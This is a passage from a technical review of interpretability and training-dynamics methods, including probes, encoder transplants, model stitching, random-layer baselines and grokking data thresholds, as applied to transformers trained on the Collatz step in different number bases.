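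*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones, is misleading, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, still presents it as the answer to doubts about probe accuracy. The 2022 paper extracts labels by prompting a language model instead of fitting a classifier to its hidden states. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, so it appeared to be the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks rely on the assumption that the network doesn't help a probe predict random labels, when in fact the network supplies the word's identity.

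Pimentel and colleagues (2020) have a more basic objection to choosing probes for their selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorising, but memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language. They recommend instead using the most accurate probe available and comparing the network with a simpler source of information.

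### Measuring what the encoder adds

Their measure, which they call the gain, is

G = I(A; R) − I(A; c(R)),

where A is the label, R is the hidden state, I is mutual information and c is a function that throws away everything in R except some basic content. For words, c keeps the identity of the word and discards its context. In English, BERT's vectors had about 4% more information about parts of speech than context-free word vectors did, and about 12% more about grammatical relations, which was the largest gain on that task in any of the eleven languages.

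For the Collatz encoder, if c keeps only the last input digit, that digit already supplies the one bit needed to determine parity. The gain is then 1 − 1 = 0, so even a perfectly accurate parity probe cannot show that the encoder added anything.

Pimentel and colleagues note in the same paper that, with ideal probes, the gain depends only on the task and not on the network, because any encoder that keeps its inputs distinct preserves all their information. For the leading digit of T(n), the gain over the last input digit would be the same for a random encoder as for a fully trained one. Real probes have limited data, which affects the estimates. In several languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, although the true gain cannot be. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needed a proper measure of how easy information is to extract.

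Usable information is one such measure. It counts only the information that a reader can extract with a limited set of functions. In the October table, a random encoder raises a linear probe's accuracy on the leading digit from 60.7% to 85.2%, although it adds no information about that digit. This suggests that the encoder increases usable information when the reader is limited to linear classifiers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* shows that, with suitable restrictions on the reader, some familiar statistics are special cases of this measure, including R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

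*Conditional probing* (2021) combines this idea with a baseline. The probe first gets the baseline B alone, and then B together with the hidden state R:

I_V(R → A | B) = H_V(A | B) − H_V(A | B, R),

where H_V is the lowest prediction loss that the permitted functions can reach. With the raw digits as B, the result for parity is zero for every encoder, because the digits leave no loss to remove. For the leading digit it can be well above zero. It would still be wise to compute it for a random encoder too, since random layers also produce combinations that the raw digits lack.

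*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a pointwise form of the framework, which gives each example its own score. The score is negative if the reader would have predicted that example better without its input. For Collatz models, one could use these scores to separate the easy even inputs from odd inputs with long carries, which an average over all integers mixes together.

In the online version of description length, which comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, a sender transmits the labels in growing blocks to a receiver who has the hidden states. The first t_1 labels have K possible values and cost log₂ K bits each. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

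L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1),

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. A probe that learns from few examples compresses most of the blocks well, so L is short.

Voita and Titov, who devised this test, applied it to the same ELMo vectors and random tags as Hewitt and Liang. On the first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the real tags still had a shorter description length, 173 kilobits against 302.

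This kind of measure could distinguish between Collatz encoders that all score 100% on parity. A probe on one-hot digits needs examples of all eight possible last digits to determine the rule, which takes about 22 random integers on average. A probe on an encoder that represented parity by a single clear direction might need only a few. But that would save at most around twenty examples, and the decoder trains on 512 at every step. Parity was easy to obtain from the start, so making it easier could hardly have shortened a delay of 40,000 steps.

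### What a probe can still show

Probes remain useful for quantities that can't easily be read off the input digits, as long as the results are compared with those from an untrained encoder. The leading digit of T(n) is one such quantity, but it isn't the hardest part of the task. It depends mostly on the parity and first digits of n, and a carry from the far end of the number changes it only occasionally. This happens with the pair from the previous section, 251 and 253 in base 8, whose successors are 774 and 1002. A probe could miss nearly all such cases and still score very well on average. Probes for the middle digits of 3n + 1, scored separately by carry length, would test the encoder where the model fails.

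A low probe score can also mislead. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with a hidden layer was 92.3% accurate at linking each word to the word it depends on, while a simpler bilinear probe was 89.0% accurate, so the simpler probe may have missed some of the relevant information. The Collatz probes also use an average over positions, whereas the decoder's cross-attention can select individual positions and its later layers can combine the information from them. A linear probe could therefore fail to detect a carry even when the encoder gives the decoder everything it needs to compute that carry quickly.

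## What happens when the encoder is frozen and the decoder is replaced?

One can freeze the encoder, attach a different decoder and see how quickly the pair learns. This directly tests whether a better decoder would turn the encoder's vectors into correct answers. In the April and June versions of the Collatz study, Gomezjurado used such replacements as the main causal evidence for a decoder bottleneck. The October version repeated one replacement with an untrained encoder for comparison.

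### Transplanting and rewinding

Let E* and D* be the encoder and decoder of a fully trained model, and let E₀ and D₀ have random weights. D₂₀₀₀ is the decoder as it was at step 2,000. The early versions of the study define four conditions:

| Condition | Starting encoder | Starting decoder | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | E₀ | D₀ | Both |
| Encoder transplant | E* | D₀ | The decoder |
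| Decoder transplant | E₀ | D* | The encoder |
| Decoder rewind | E* | D₂₀₀₀ | The decoder |

In an encoder transplant, the encoder maps the number 173 to the same three vectors at every training step, and the new decoder has to learn to decode them. In a decoder transplant, the decoder can already produce correct answers from the vectors of E*, so the new encoder has to learn to produce vectors with the same layout. In a decoder rewind, the decoder has been partly trained to write digits, but only from the vectors of an early encoder.

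Rewinding allows a particularly clean comparison because the decoder is trained twice from the same weights, first with the encoder from step 2,000, which keeps changing, and then with the finished encoder, which is frozen. If the decoder learns faster in the rewind, the cause must be that the encoder is better or that it no longer changes.

### The April runs and their replications

In the main runs of the April version, a new decoder on the finished encoder reached 70% exact match at step 24,000, while training from scratch took until step 66,000. The rewound decoder reached 97.6%, compared with 86.1% from scratch. An appendix to the same version repeats the experiments with two more data seeds, which change the integers in the training set. These are the accuracies at step 200,000:

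| Condition | Main run | Data seed 10 | Data seed 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 86.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| Encoder transplant | 70% by step 24,000 | 54.4% | 93.6% |
| Decoder rewind | 97.6% | 62.0% | 95.9% |

Training from scratch ended ahead of both interventions on both added seeds. Averaged over all three seeds, it scored 92.3% and rewinding scored 85.2%, which reverses the result of the main run. The main run happened to compare the best of the three rewinds with the worst of the three runs from scratch.

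Sampling error in the test can't explain these differences. Each score comes from 5,000 held-out integers, and the 95% interval around 54.4% extends only from 53.0% to 55.7%. The variation is between training runs. On seed 10, training from scratch did well, but both interventions, which share a frozen encoder, did badly. If the encoder had finished learning and only the decoder had more to learn, freezing the encoder should not have lowered the score by 32 to 40 percentage points.

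The replications report final accuracy but not learning speed, so the transplants could still have learned faster at first and then stalled. However, the speed claim used a slow baseline. The study's long base-8 run made its jump near step 44,000, so against that run the transplant's lead would be closer to 20,000 steps than 42,000.

The June version reports mean accuracies of 97.8% for rewound decoders and 96.9% for joint training. These means must come from a different set of runs, because a mean that high could include April's 62.0% only if at least seventeen other runs had perfect scores. Gomezjurado concluded from these means that further encoder training is unproductive once the residue probes reach their maximum accuracy. However, the probes for parity and for remainders modulo 4 and 8 were already over 99% accurate at step 2,000, whereas the frozen encoder in these runs came from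 the end of training. The result therefore shows that a fully trained encoder needs no more training, but it provides little evidence about an encoder on the plateau.

### Why a fast new decoder points to the encoder

Suppose the transplant had sped up learning on every seed. The important result would be how long the new decoder took to learn to use the trained encoder's output. Its ability to learn this is unsurprising, because the original decoder already did.

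Under the decoder hypothesis, the encoder's features are in place early, and the decoder is slow to learn to use them. A new decoder should therefore need about as long to train as the original did, even with a trained encoder. Under the encoder hypothesis, the encoder is the slow part to train, so a new decoder should learn quickly once the encoder is trained. A transplant that takes 24,000 steps instead of 66,000 fits the encoder hypothesis better, although the April version presented it as support for the decoder hypothesis.

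In ordinary training the decoder has to keep adjusting as the encoder changes, so some of the 42,000 steps may come from training the two together. Assigning 24,000 steps of the delay to the decoder and all 42,000 to the encoder would therefore be too simple.

The predictions differ most clearly for an encoder taken from the plateau:

| A new decoder learns from | Decoder hypothesis | Encoder hypothesis |
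|---|---|---|
| A finished encoder | Slowly | Quickly |
| An encoder from the plateau | About as well as from a finished encoder | Much more slowly than from a finished encoder |
| An untrained encoder | Much more slowly than from a plateau encoder | Slowly, perhaps not much worse than from a plateau encoder |

The last row matters because a decoder with enough examples might learn the whole task from almost any encoder. In that case all three encoders would give similar results, and we could not use the experiment to distinguish the hypotheses.

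### Encoders from other bases and tasks

In the June version, Gomezjurado also moved an encoder trained in base 24, an easy base for these models, into a model for base 2. Across six seeds, accuracy was 75.1% with the transplanted encoder and 36.5% when training from scratch, and accuracy on odd inputs rose about fourfold. This result is better replicated than the April interventions, and it is direct evidence that a better encoder removes much of the difficulty, as the encoder hypothesis predicts.

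Part of the gain may come from the stability of a frozen encoder. In one binary run described in the April version, exact match peaked at 56.0% at step 16,000, then collapsed to zero and never recovered. The encoder collapsed at about the same time: its participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the vectors effectively occupy, fell from 5.2 to 1.0 between two checkpoints. A frozen encoder can't collapse like that, whatever base it comes from. If some of the six runs from scratch failed this way, stability would explain part of the transplant's advantage. A frozen random encoder would be equally stable, so it would make a good control.

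Transfers between tasks are harder to interpret. Gomezjurado froze a Collatz encoder and trained a new decoder to output the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers between 1 and 1,000. The combined model scored 63.2%, against 72.6% for a model trained on the task from scratch. Two random integers in this range have no common factor greater than 1 about 61% of the time, so always answering 1 would score about the same. The model with the frozen encoder beat that baseline by only about 2 points, compared with about 12 for the model trained from scratch, though the June version treated the frozen encoder's result as positive evidence that Collatz training produces broadly useful features.

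In the opposite direction, a new Collatz decoder on a frozen GCD encoder stayed at 9.5% for 178,000 steps, while training from scratch reached 86.1%. So freezing a trained encoder can greatly reduce performance. The June version repeated the comparison after matching the input formats of the two tasks and reported identical transfer scores, 63.2% and 9.5%. New training runs would rarely match old ones this closely, so it is unclear how much this control adds.

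The June version also froze an encoder trained on one Collatz step and trained new decoders to predict two steps. The plateau and late jump reappeared on all three seeds, though the plateau was shorter. Gomezjurado interpreted the plateau as the time the decoder needs to learn to use existing features. However, the second step has its own parity test and carries, which the encoder's training did not require it to compute. For 173, the decoder has to get from 520 to 260 as well as from 173 to 520. The plateau may be the time the decoder takes to learn that extra arithmetic.

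### Freezing the encoder during the plateau

A snapshot sweep freezes copies of the encoder from several points in training and trains a new decoder on each frozen copy. The June and October versions both include one, with conflicting results. In June, new decoders scored between 65% and 80%, with no clear rise as the encoder came from later in training. In October, accuracy rose from 30.3% with the encoder from step 2,000 to 93.5% with the encoder from step 500,000.

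The flat result favours the decoder hypothesis and the rising one favours the encoder hypothesis, but the two sweeps did not measure exactly the same thing. In October each decoder trained for only 1,000 steps. The June decoders scored at least 65% even on early encoders, so they probably had more training or more data. This can't explain the whole difference, because extra training should also have helped on late encoders, where the June scores were lower than October's. Those June scores were also well below the 97.8% that the June version gives for rewound decoders on a finished encoder.

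The training data may explain some of the discrepancy. If the June sweep supplied new integers at every step, as that version's wording suggests, its decoders could have learned much of the arithmetic themselves, and the encoder's age would have mattered less. A flat line supports the decoder hypothesis only if a decoder on an untrained encoder scores well below it.

The October sweep is more informative because its short training runs were evidently long enough. A new decoder reached 93.5% after 1,000 steps on the finished encoder, so a decoder can quickly learn to read well-prepared vectors. After the same 1,000 steps on the encoder from step 2,000, a new decoder reached only 30.3%. The parity probe in the April version was already 99.7% accurate at that step, so the early encoder lacked something other than parity, and the missing part was much of what makes the finished encoder easy to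 decode.

October's sweep used a single seed, and April's rewinds differed by 36 points between data seeds. The sweep's 63-point rise seems too large to attribute to the seed alone. A bigger problem is that the sweep omits the checkpoint at step 20,000, in the middle of the plateau, where the hypotheses differ most.

Training was also too short to show how long a decoder would need on the step-2,000 encoder. If 5,000 steps were enough, that encoder could have supported correct answers long before the jump, and a weaker version of the decoder hypothesis would remain plausible. If the decoder needed 40,000 steps, the early encoder would have been no help. Training decoders for longer on the same snapshots would show which is true.

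### Joining two trained parts

Training far fewer weights is one way to reduce the dependence on a training budget. The new decoder in a transplant has about 6.3 million weights in its layers, more than enough to learn arithmetic as well as how to use the encoder's output. Model stitching instead joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another and trains only a small connection between them.

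Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the loss of a stitched model as

L_ℓ(r; A) = min over s in S of L(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r),

where r is the frozen lower part of one network, A_{>ℓ} is everything above layer ℓ in network A, and S is a family of simple maps. The stitching penalty is this loss minus the loss of A on its own. If the penalty is zero or negative, r serves A at least as well as A's own lower layers do.

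For a Collatz model, r could be the encoder from step 2,000 and A_{>ℓ} the finished decoder. A linear map applied separately to each encoder vector would have 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, about a hundredth as many as the decoder. It could rotate and rescale the early vectors into the layout the finished decoder uses, but it could not compute a carry, because it is linear and acts on one position at a time.

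Bansal and colleagues tried a version of the snapshot sweep on networks that classify small photographs. They took the lower layers of a network after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the training data and stitched them to the upper layers from pass 80. Longer-trained lower layers gave better results even though the upper layers had not been trained with them, and the earliest layers stopped improving soonest. When they varied the number of training images instead, the first few layers needed little data and the middle layers needed much more. Different parts of one network can therefore need different amounts of data, which a single learning curve for the whole network would not show.

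They also stitched an untrained network to a trained one, to check that the connecting map was not solving the task on its own. The penalty was high, especially when the untrained part had many layers. They found that training all the upper layers instead can fail to distinguish a trained lower part from a random one. An encoder transplant allows at least as much freedom, because it trains the whole decoder.

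Successful stitching can also be misleading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that they could connect a late layer of one image network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the map was finding vectors that happened to produce the right output but differed from those the receiving layer normally gets.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise plain patches of colour. The two networks stitched together were 100% accurate when tested on the colours, although the images contained no digits. They then replaced the lower network with noise, choosing a random vector for each of ten classes and adding small random variations. Stitching this noise into a digit classifier also succeeded. The connecting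 map only had to send each of the ten clusters to a region that the upper layers already treated as a separate class.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such failures to the method not accounting for invariances, the changes to the input that leave a network's vectors unaffected. Two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they are invariant to quite different changes.

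The clusters of noise work because each cluster is effectively a label. Using clusters as labels would be much harder in the Collatz task, which has thousands of possible answers rather than ten. Successfully stitching an early encoder to the finished decoder would therefore be strong evidence that the encoder already produced the information a decoder needs. Failure would be weaker evidence that it did not, because the early vectors might contain everything a new decoder needs in a form that no linear map can convert for the old one.

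### An untrained encoder as the control

For the October version, Gomezjurado took the encoder of a converged base-8 model, froze it along with its position vectors, and trained new decoders on it. Other decoders trained on a frozen encoder with random weights, and a third group of models trained from scratch. Each condition had three data seeds. With 1,000 training integers, the results were:

| Condition | Exact match |
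|---|---|
| New decoder on the trained encoder | 96% |
| New decoder on a random encoder | 27% |
| Training from scratch | 37% |

Models trained from scratch stayed at the familiar plateau, while new decoders on the trained encoder avoided it and generalised within a few thousand steps. Decoders on a frozen random encoder did worse than models trained from scratch, which rules out the possibility that freezing an encoder helps in itself, perhaps by giving the decoder a stable input. The benefit must come from what the trained encoder had learned.

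These decoders all had the same design and were newly initialized. If slow learning in the decoder had caused the plateau, the decoders on the trained encoder should have plateaued too. This is the strongest evidence in any of the three versions that the decoder is not slow regardless of its input. But it comes from an encoder that had finished training, so the claim that the encoder caused the plateau also depends on the October sweep.

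With 50,000 integers drawn from 1 to 200,000, decoders on the random encoder reached the same final accuracy as decoders on the trained one, and training from scratch reached it sooner than either. A new decoder can therefore learn the Collatz step from an untrained encoder's vectors, given enough examples. This means that any experiment with abundant data will make every encoder look good enough.

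The tie between the two encoders needs some caution because the trained encoder had learned only from integers up to 10,000, which have at most five digits in base 8. About 84% of the integers up to 200,000 have six, so most inputs were longer than any in its training, and the sixth digit used a position vector that training had never adjusted. An encoder trained on the longer numbers might have kept an advantage, at least in speed, but that would not change the finding that a random encoder is sufficient.

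### What a trained encoder carries over

A trained encoder retains the effects of the labelled examples it has seen. In October's comparison, the encoder had already trained on 1,000 integers and their successors. If the new decoder then trains on a different 1,000, the combined model has used up to 2,000, while the models trained from scratch have used 1,000. A fairer baseline would train those models on 2,000 integers too.

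The test set may also overlap with the encoder's training data. If the held-out integers exclude only those in the decoder's training set, the encoder will have trained on the answers for nearly a tenth of them. That could add several points to the trained encoder's score, but it could not produce a gap of 69 points.

Extra labels are not a full explanation either, because the base-8 model described earlier reached 95.7% with a training set of only 1,000 integers, given enough steps. The new decoder mainly benefits from the encoder's long training on those labels. Gomezjurado says features learned during the delay can replace training data, and they can equally be said to replace training time.

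The October version also used linear classifiers to identify some of these features. The classifiers needed about the same number of labelled integers to recover n mod 8 from the trained encoder as from the random one. For the leading digit of the answer, a few hundred labels were enough with the trained encoder, while accuracy with the random encoder was lower at every number of labels tried. The trained encoder had evidently begun to compute the answer rather than just storing the input in a convenient form.

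That limits what any transplant from the end of training can show. In the extreme case, the encoder might compute all of 1010 from 255 and leave the decoder only to copy the result. A new decoder would learn this quickly, but its speed would show only that copying is easy, not that the original decoder had failed to use good information during the plateau.

On the plateau itself, the encoder may hold something like a rough answer that is right for most even inputs and wrong for most odd ones, similar to the noisy label in the parity example from Whitney and colleagues. A new decoder could quickly match the accuracy of that rough answer and then stop improving, while a decoder working from barely processed digits would start lower but might overtake it with enough examples. The amount of data mattered a great deal for October's encoders, where the 69-point difference at 1,000 integers had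 vanished at 50,000.

### How much can random layers do?

Even a random encoder may be a usable basis for arithmetic, since random transformers can be surprisingly capable. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the layers of two-layer decoder-only models at their random starting weights. They trained only the input vectors for tokens and positions, along with the output head. With 1,024-dimensional hidden states, these models were 100% accurate on addition modulo 199 and on adding ten-digit numbers written with the units digit first. With only 16 dimensions, they scored 1.3% and 26.6%, respectively.

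Zhong and Andreas explain this as subspace selection. Training chooses input vectors that steer the hidden states into a small subspace where the random layers already roughly compute the required function, and the output head maps the result to output tokens. Wide networks have many more such subspaces. Some tasks need more dimensions than a small subspace can provide. For example, a narrower random model memorised 4.5% of a table of 262,144 arbitrary entries, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained model of the same size.

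Success also depended on which of the surrounding parts they trained:

| Parts trained around the random layers | Addition modulo 199 | Ten-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors, position vectors and output head | 100% | 100% |
| Token vectors and output head | 100% | 48.5% |
| Token and position vectors | 1.2% | 100% |
| Output head only | 0.4% | 27.3% |

When only the output head was trained, the models got 47.9% of the modular arithmetic training examples right but did no better than chance on the test examples. A linear map on random features could memorise many answers without finding the rule. For ten-digit addition, every batch contained new examples, so the models that scored perfectly had plenty of data, as did October's successful random encoder, with 50,000 integers.

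Random layers can also allow some learning but still be worse than trained ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares a frozen random six-layer transformer with six frozen layers of the same width from Gemma 4, a pretrained language model. On addition, the training loss with the random layers fell, then levelled off above the loss with the Gemma layers.

October's random-encoder control is stricter than Zhong and Andreas's main experiment because it freezes the input side of the encoder, including the position vectors. It is also more lenient, because it trains a full six-layer decoder where their most restricted condition trains a linear map. Zhong and Andreas's results suggest also testing a random encoder whose token and position vectors train while its layers stay frozen. If this encoder came close to 96% with 1,000 integers, the long training of the encoder's layers would matter much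 less than the October result implies. If it stayed near 27%, there would be a much stronger case that the layers had learned something essential during the plateau.

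## Could a shortage of training examples explain the delay?

New decoders on an untrained encoder failed with 1,000 training integers and succeeded with 50,000, so the amount of data can determine whether a model generalises. In the October version of the Collatz study, Gomezjurado attributes the long delay to a shortage of distinct integers and reports that every run fits its training set early. The delay is therefore grokking rather than ordinary slow learning.

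### The data threshold

The data threshold is the number of distinct training integers at which held-out exact match first reaches 90% within a fixed number of steps. It is about 400 in base 6, 6,000 in base 8 and 7,000 in base 2. Halving is easy in all three bases, so the threshold mostly reflects how much data the odd rule needs. A model that gets every even input right must still get 80% of odd inputs right to reach 90% overall.

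The original base-8 run reached 95.7% with only 1,000 integers. This is compatible with a threshold of 6,000 because that run lasted far longer and its integers went up to only 10,000. October's larger training sets, some with 32,000 integers or more, must have come from the wider range of 1 to 200,000. Also, a threshold measured under a step limit can't show that a model with less data would never generalise.

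October's base-8 runs with 1,000 integers do not settle this question, because not all of them repeated the jump before they stopped. By contrast, April's two additional runs from scratch had passed 94% by step 200,000.

Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, measured thresholds in a similar way, with a limit of 50,000 training steps. They point out that the result depends on the limit, the required accuracy and the sizes tested. Their models for three-digit multiplication generalised faster with more data until the benefit levelled off. In a second task, filling in a table of scores for aligning two strings of letters, models generalised more slowly with the largest training sets than with intermediate ones. More data therefore does not always speed up learning, although multiplication is more similar to the Collatz step than the alignment task is.

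### One training set, or new integers at every step?

A shortage of data can explain the original models' plateau only if they trained on a small, fixed set. The June version's statement that "each training step draws 1,000 samples" seems to rule this out.

Other details in the same version conflict with that statement. The batch size is 512, so a single step could not have used 1,000 examples. The description of the binary run also mentions a model memorising "its 1,000 training examples", which makes sense only if the set was fixed. Fixed sets of 1,000 integers in the October version also reproduced the original plateau. Most likely, 1,000 was always the size of a set drawn once, as described in the October version. It is less clear how the earlier experiments with special sampling rules, described below, drew their data.

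### Why there might be a threshold at all

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of why training set size matters. In this theory, a network can fit its training data with either of two internal mechanisms, or circuits, one that memorises examples and one that computes the general rule. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This penalty favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces equally confident answers from smaller weights.

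The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, while the generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same because it already handles new examples. The two are equally efficient at the critical dataset size. Above that size, training eventually shifts from the memorising circuit, which forms quickly, to the generalising one, which forms slowly, resulting in grokking. Far below it, the network keeps memorising.

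Varma and colleagues confirmed predictions of the theory on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but generalising networks did not. Networks that had already generalised went back to memorising when they continued training on a small enough subset of the data. The subset size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

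Unlike the October threshold, the critical dataset size concerns where training ends up, however long that takes. Varma and colleagues estimate that it lies well below any size at which researchers had demonstrated grokking, since the delay grows extremely fast as data becomes scarce. Some of their runs just above it stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data. If the theory applies to the Collatz models, the critical size for base 8 and integers up to 10,000 is probably below 1,000, because several runs with 1,000 integers generalised. Continuing to train a finished model on smaller and smaller subsets would locate the critical size without the long wait.

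Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, describe three outcomes, depending on whether the data is insufficient, sufficient or surplus. With too little data the network only memorises, with somewhat more it generalises after a delay, and with plenty it memorises and generalises at about the same time. In their models of addition modulo 113, the delay was longest near the critical data size, where the network fitted its training set within 500 steps but took about 3,500 to generalise. With more data, both took about 500 steps. A base-8 Collatz model generalises after a delay with 1,000 integers and without one with 32,000.

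More training data can shorten the delay sharply. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a power law to 297 runs that grokked and found that doubling the share of the data used for training made generalisation about 4.1 times faster. If the same law held for Collatz models, going from 1,000 to 4,000 integers would shorten a delay of 44,000 steps to about 2,600. The fit leaves out runs that never generalised, so it probably understates how sharply the delay grows as the training set shrinks towards the critical size.

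### How a carry travels through 3n + 1

None of this explains why base 8 should need fifteen times as many integers as base 6. Gomezjurado attributes the difference to the carries in 3n + 1. Number the digits d_0, d_1, d_2 and so on from the right, and let c_i be the carry into digit i. The "+ 1" acts as a first carry, c_0 = 1. At each position in base b,

3d_i + c_i = b·c_{i+1} + e_i,

where e_i is the output digit and c_{i+1} is the carry to the next position. The number 173 is 445 in base 6 and 255 in base 8:

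| Digit of 173 | Base 6 | Base 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 3·5 + 1 = 16, write 4, carry 2 | 3·5 + 1 = 16, write 0, carry 2 |
| Middle | 3·4 + 2 = 14, write 2, carry 2 | 3·5 + 2 = 17, write 1, carry 2 |
| First | 3·4 + 2 = 14, write 2, carry 2 | 3·2 + 2 = 8, write 0, carry 1 |
| Answer (520) | 2224 | 1010 |

The two columns look equally difficult until the last digit changes. Replacing the final 5 with a 1 gives 169 in both bases, and the last digit no longer produces a carry. In base 6, the middle digit now gives 12 instead of 14. It still carries 2, so the first digit is unaffected and the answer is 2204, which differs from 2224 in one place. In base 8, the middle digit gives 15 instead of 17, so it carries 1 instead of 2. The first digit then gives 7 instead of 8 and carries nothing. The answer is 774, which shares no digit with 1010 and is one digit shorter.

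A carry has no distant effects when 3 divides the base b. The incoming carry is always 0, 1 or 2. Since 3d_i and b are both multiples of 3, the remainder when 3d_i is divided by b is also a multiple of 3, so it is at most b − 3. Adding the incoming carry brings it to at most b − 1, which is too small to increase the outgoing carry. The outgoing carry is therefore 3d_i/b rounded down, regardless of the incoming carry, and each output digit depends on only two neighbouring input digits.

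If 3 does not divide b, the remainder of 3d_i divided by b takes every value from 0 to b − 1 exactly once as d_i runs over the digits. The incoming carry makes a difference for exactly two digits, those with remainder b − 2 or b − 1. In base 8 these digits are 2 and 5, the only digits in 255. In base 2 they are 0 and 1, so the incoming carry makes a difference for every digit.

The conditional entropy H(c_{i+1} | d_i), the uncertainty about the outgoing carry remaining once the digit is known, is a natural measure of this dependence. It is zero when 3 divides the base. Otherwise, if the three incoming carries are equally likely, it is about 1.84/b bits, or 0.92 in base 2 and 0.23 in base 8.

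The measure may explain why some bases need more data. In base 6, the odd rule involves only 36 pairs of neighbouring digits, and a few hundred integers contain each pair many times. In base 8, a change in the carry can travel further, but only through a run of 2s and 5s. Two neighbouring digits form such a run one time in 16, and three digits one time in 64, so a small training set has few examples of the longest dependencies.

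The June version used a different measure, the uncertainty about the last two output digits given the last two input digits. For the odd rule this is zero in every base, because the carry starts at the right-hand end and digits further left can't affect the last two output digits. By this measure, halving should be easiest in odd bases, but the models did comparatively badly in them. The October explanation is based on how a carry passes through a digit anywhere in the number, so it can distinguish bases that the earlier measure could not.

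### Predictions made before training

The models needed several times fewer integers in the bases with local carries, as Gomezjurado had predicted before training them. Input length can't explain this. Numbers are slightly longer in base 6 than in base 8, yet base 6 needs far less data. Binary numbers are about three times as long as base-8 numbers, but their threshold is only about a sixth higher.

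The number of different output symbols cannot explain it either. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found that this number mattered more than the structure of the calculation in a very small transformer. With 2,000 examples of a sum of two products, all ten runs succeeded modulo 8, but only four of ten succeeded modulo 10. Switching to a product of sums modulo 10 reduced the successes only from four to three. In the Collatz task, however, binary has the fewest digit symbols and the highest threshold of the three bases.

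The gap between bases 6 and 8 may nevertheless exaggerate the importance of carries, because base 6 has another advantage. For odd n,

3n + 1 = 6·(n − 1)/2 + 4,

so a base-6 model can find the answer by halving n, rounding down and writing a 4 at the end. For 173, half is 86 after rounding, which is 222 in base 6, and the answer is 2224. The two Collatz rules are nearly the same calculation in this base. That isn't true in base 12 or 24, where the carries are equally local.

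The 5n + 1 map, which replaces the multiplier 3 with 5, tests the explanation with the same digits and input lengths. Carries are local when 5 divides the base, so base 10 should become easy and base 6 should lose its advantage. The October results matched this prediction. The June version had already reported that models did best on odd inputs in bases divisible by the multiplier, such as base 10 for 5n + 1 and base 14 for 7n + 1. Both examples have the same shortcut as base 6. For odd n, 5n + 1 in base 10 is half of n, rounded down, followed by a 6, so 173 gives 866.

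Division by 3 has no separate rules for even and odd numbers, so the shortcut does not arise. In long division, the remainder passes from left to right. If r is the incoming remainder and d the current digit, the next remainder is

r′ = (b·r + d) mod 3.

When 3 divides b, the first term disappears and r′ depends only on d, whereas in base 8 or base 10 it depends on every digit to the left. The bases that are easy for 3n + 1 should therefore also be easy for division, and Gomezjurado found that they were. This result supports the role of local carries without the complication in base 6.

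Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, isolated carries in another way, by keeping the base fixed and changing the carry rule. They used several unusual rules that still give a consistent form of addition. How well simple networks learned each version closely tracked measures of the rule's structure, including how often a carry occurs.

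The predicted order also held for decoder-only transformers and at three model sizes. The effect of size is less clear. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models needed more data before they generalised on film reviews, while on the Collatz task larger models needed less. The tasks are so different that neither result is likely to hold generally.

### What the carry measure does not explain

The measure separates bases with local carries from the rest, but it is much less successful within each group. It is four times as high in base 2 as in base 8, while their thresholds are 7,000 and 6,000. The earlier base sweep, which trained models for up to 500,000 steps, shows further exceptions. These are the final scores that the June version gives for the standard Collatz step:

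| Base | Digits whose outgoing carry depends on the incoming one | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 18, 24 | None | 99.4% to 99.8% |
| 36 | None | 97.1% |
| 48 | None | 93.7% |
| 9, 27 | None | 92.1%, 92.4% |
| 32 | 2 of 32 | 96.3% |
| 16 | 2 of 16 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 2 of 10 | 99.0% |
| 8 | 2 of 8 | 97.3% |
| 4 | 2 of 4 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 0% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the same version reports both 93% and 95.7% for base 8. But the low scores in bases 9 and 27 have a clear mathematical explanation. In an odd base, a number is odd when the sum of its digits is odd, so the model has to use every digit to choose between halving and 3n + 1. Halving then passes a remainder from left to right through the digits. The carry measure covers only 3n + 1, so it doesn't reflect either difficulty. Charton's models for long Collatz steps also did worst in base 3, where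 the measure is zero.

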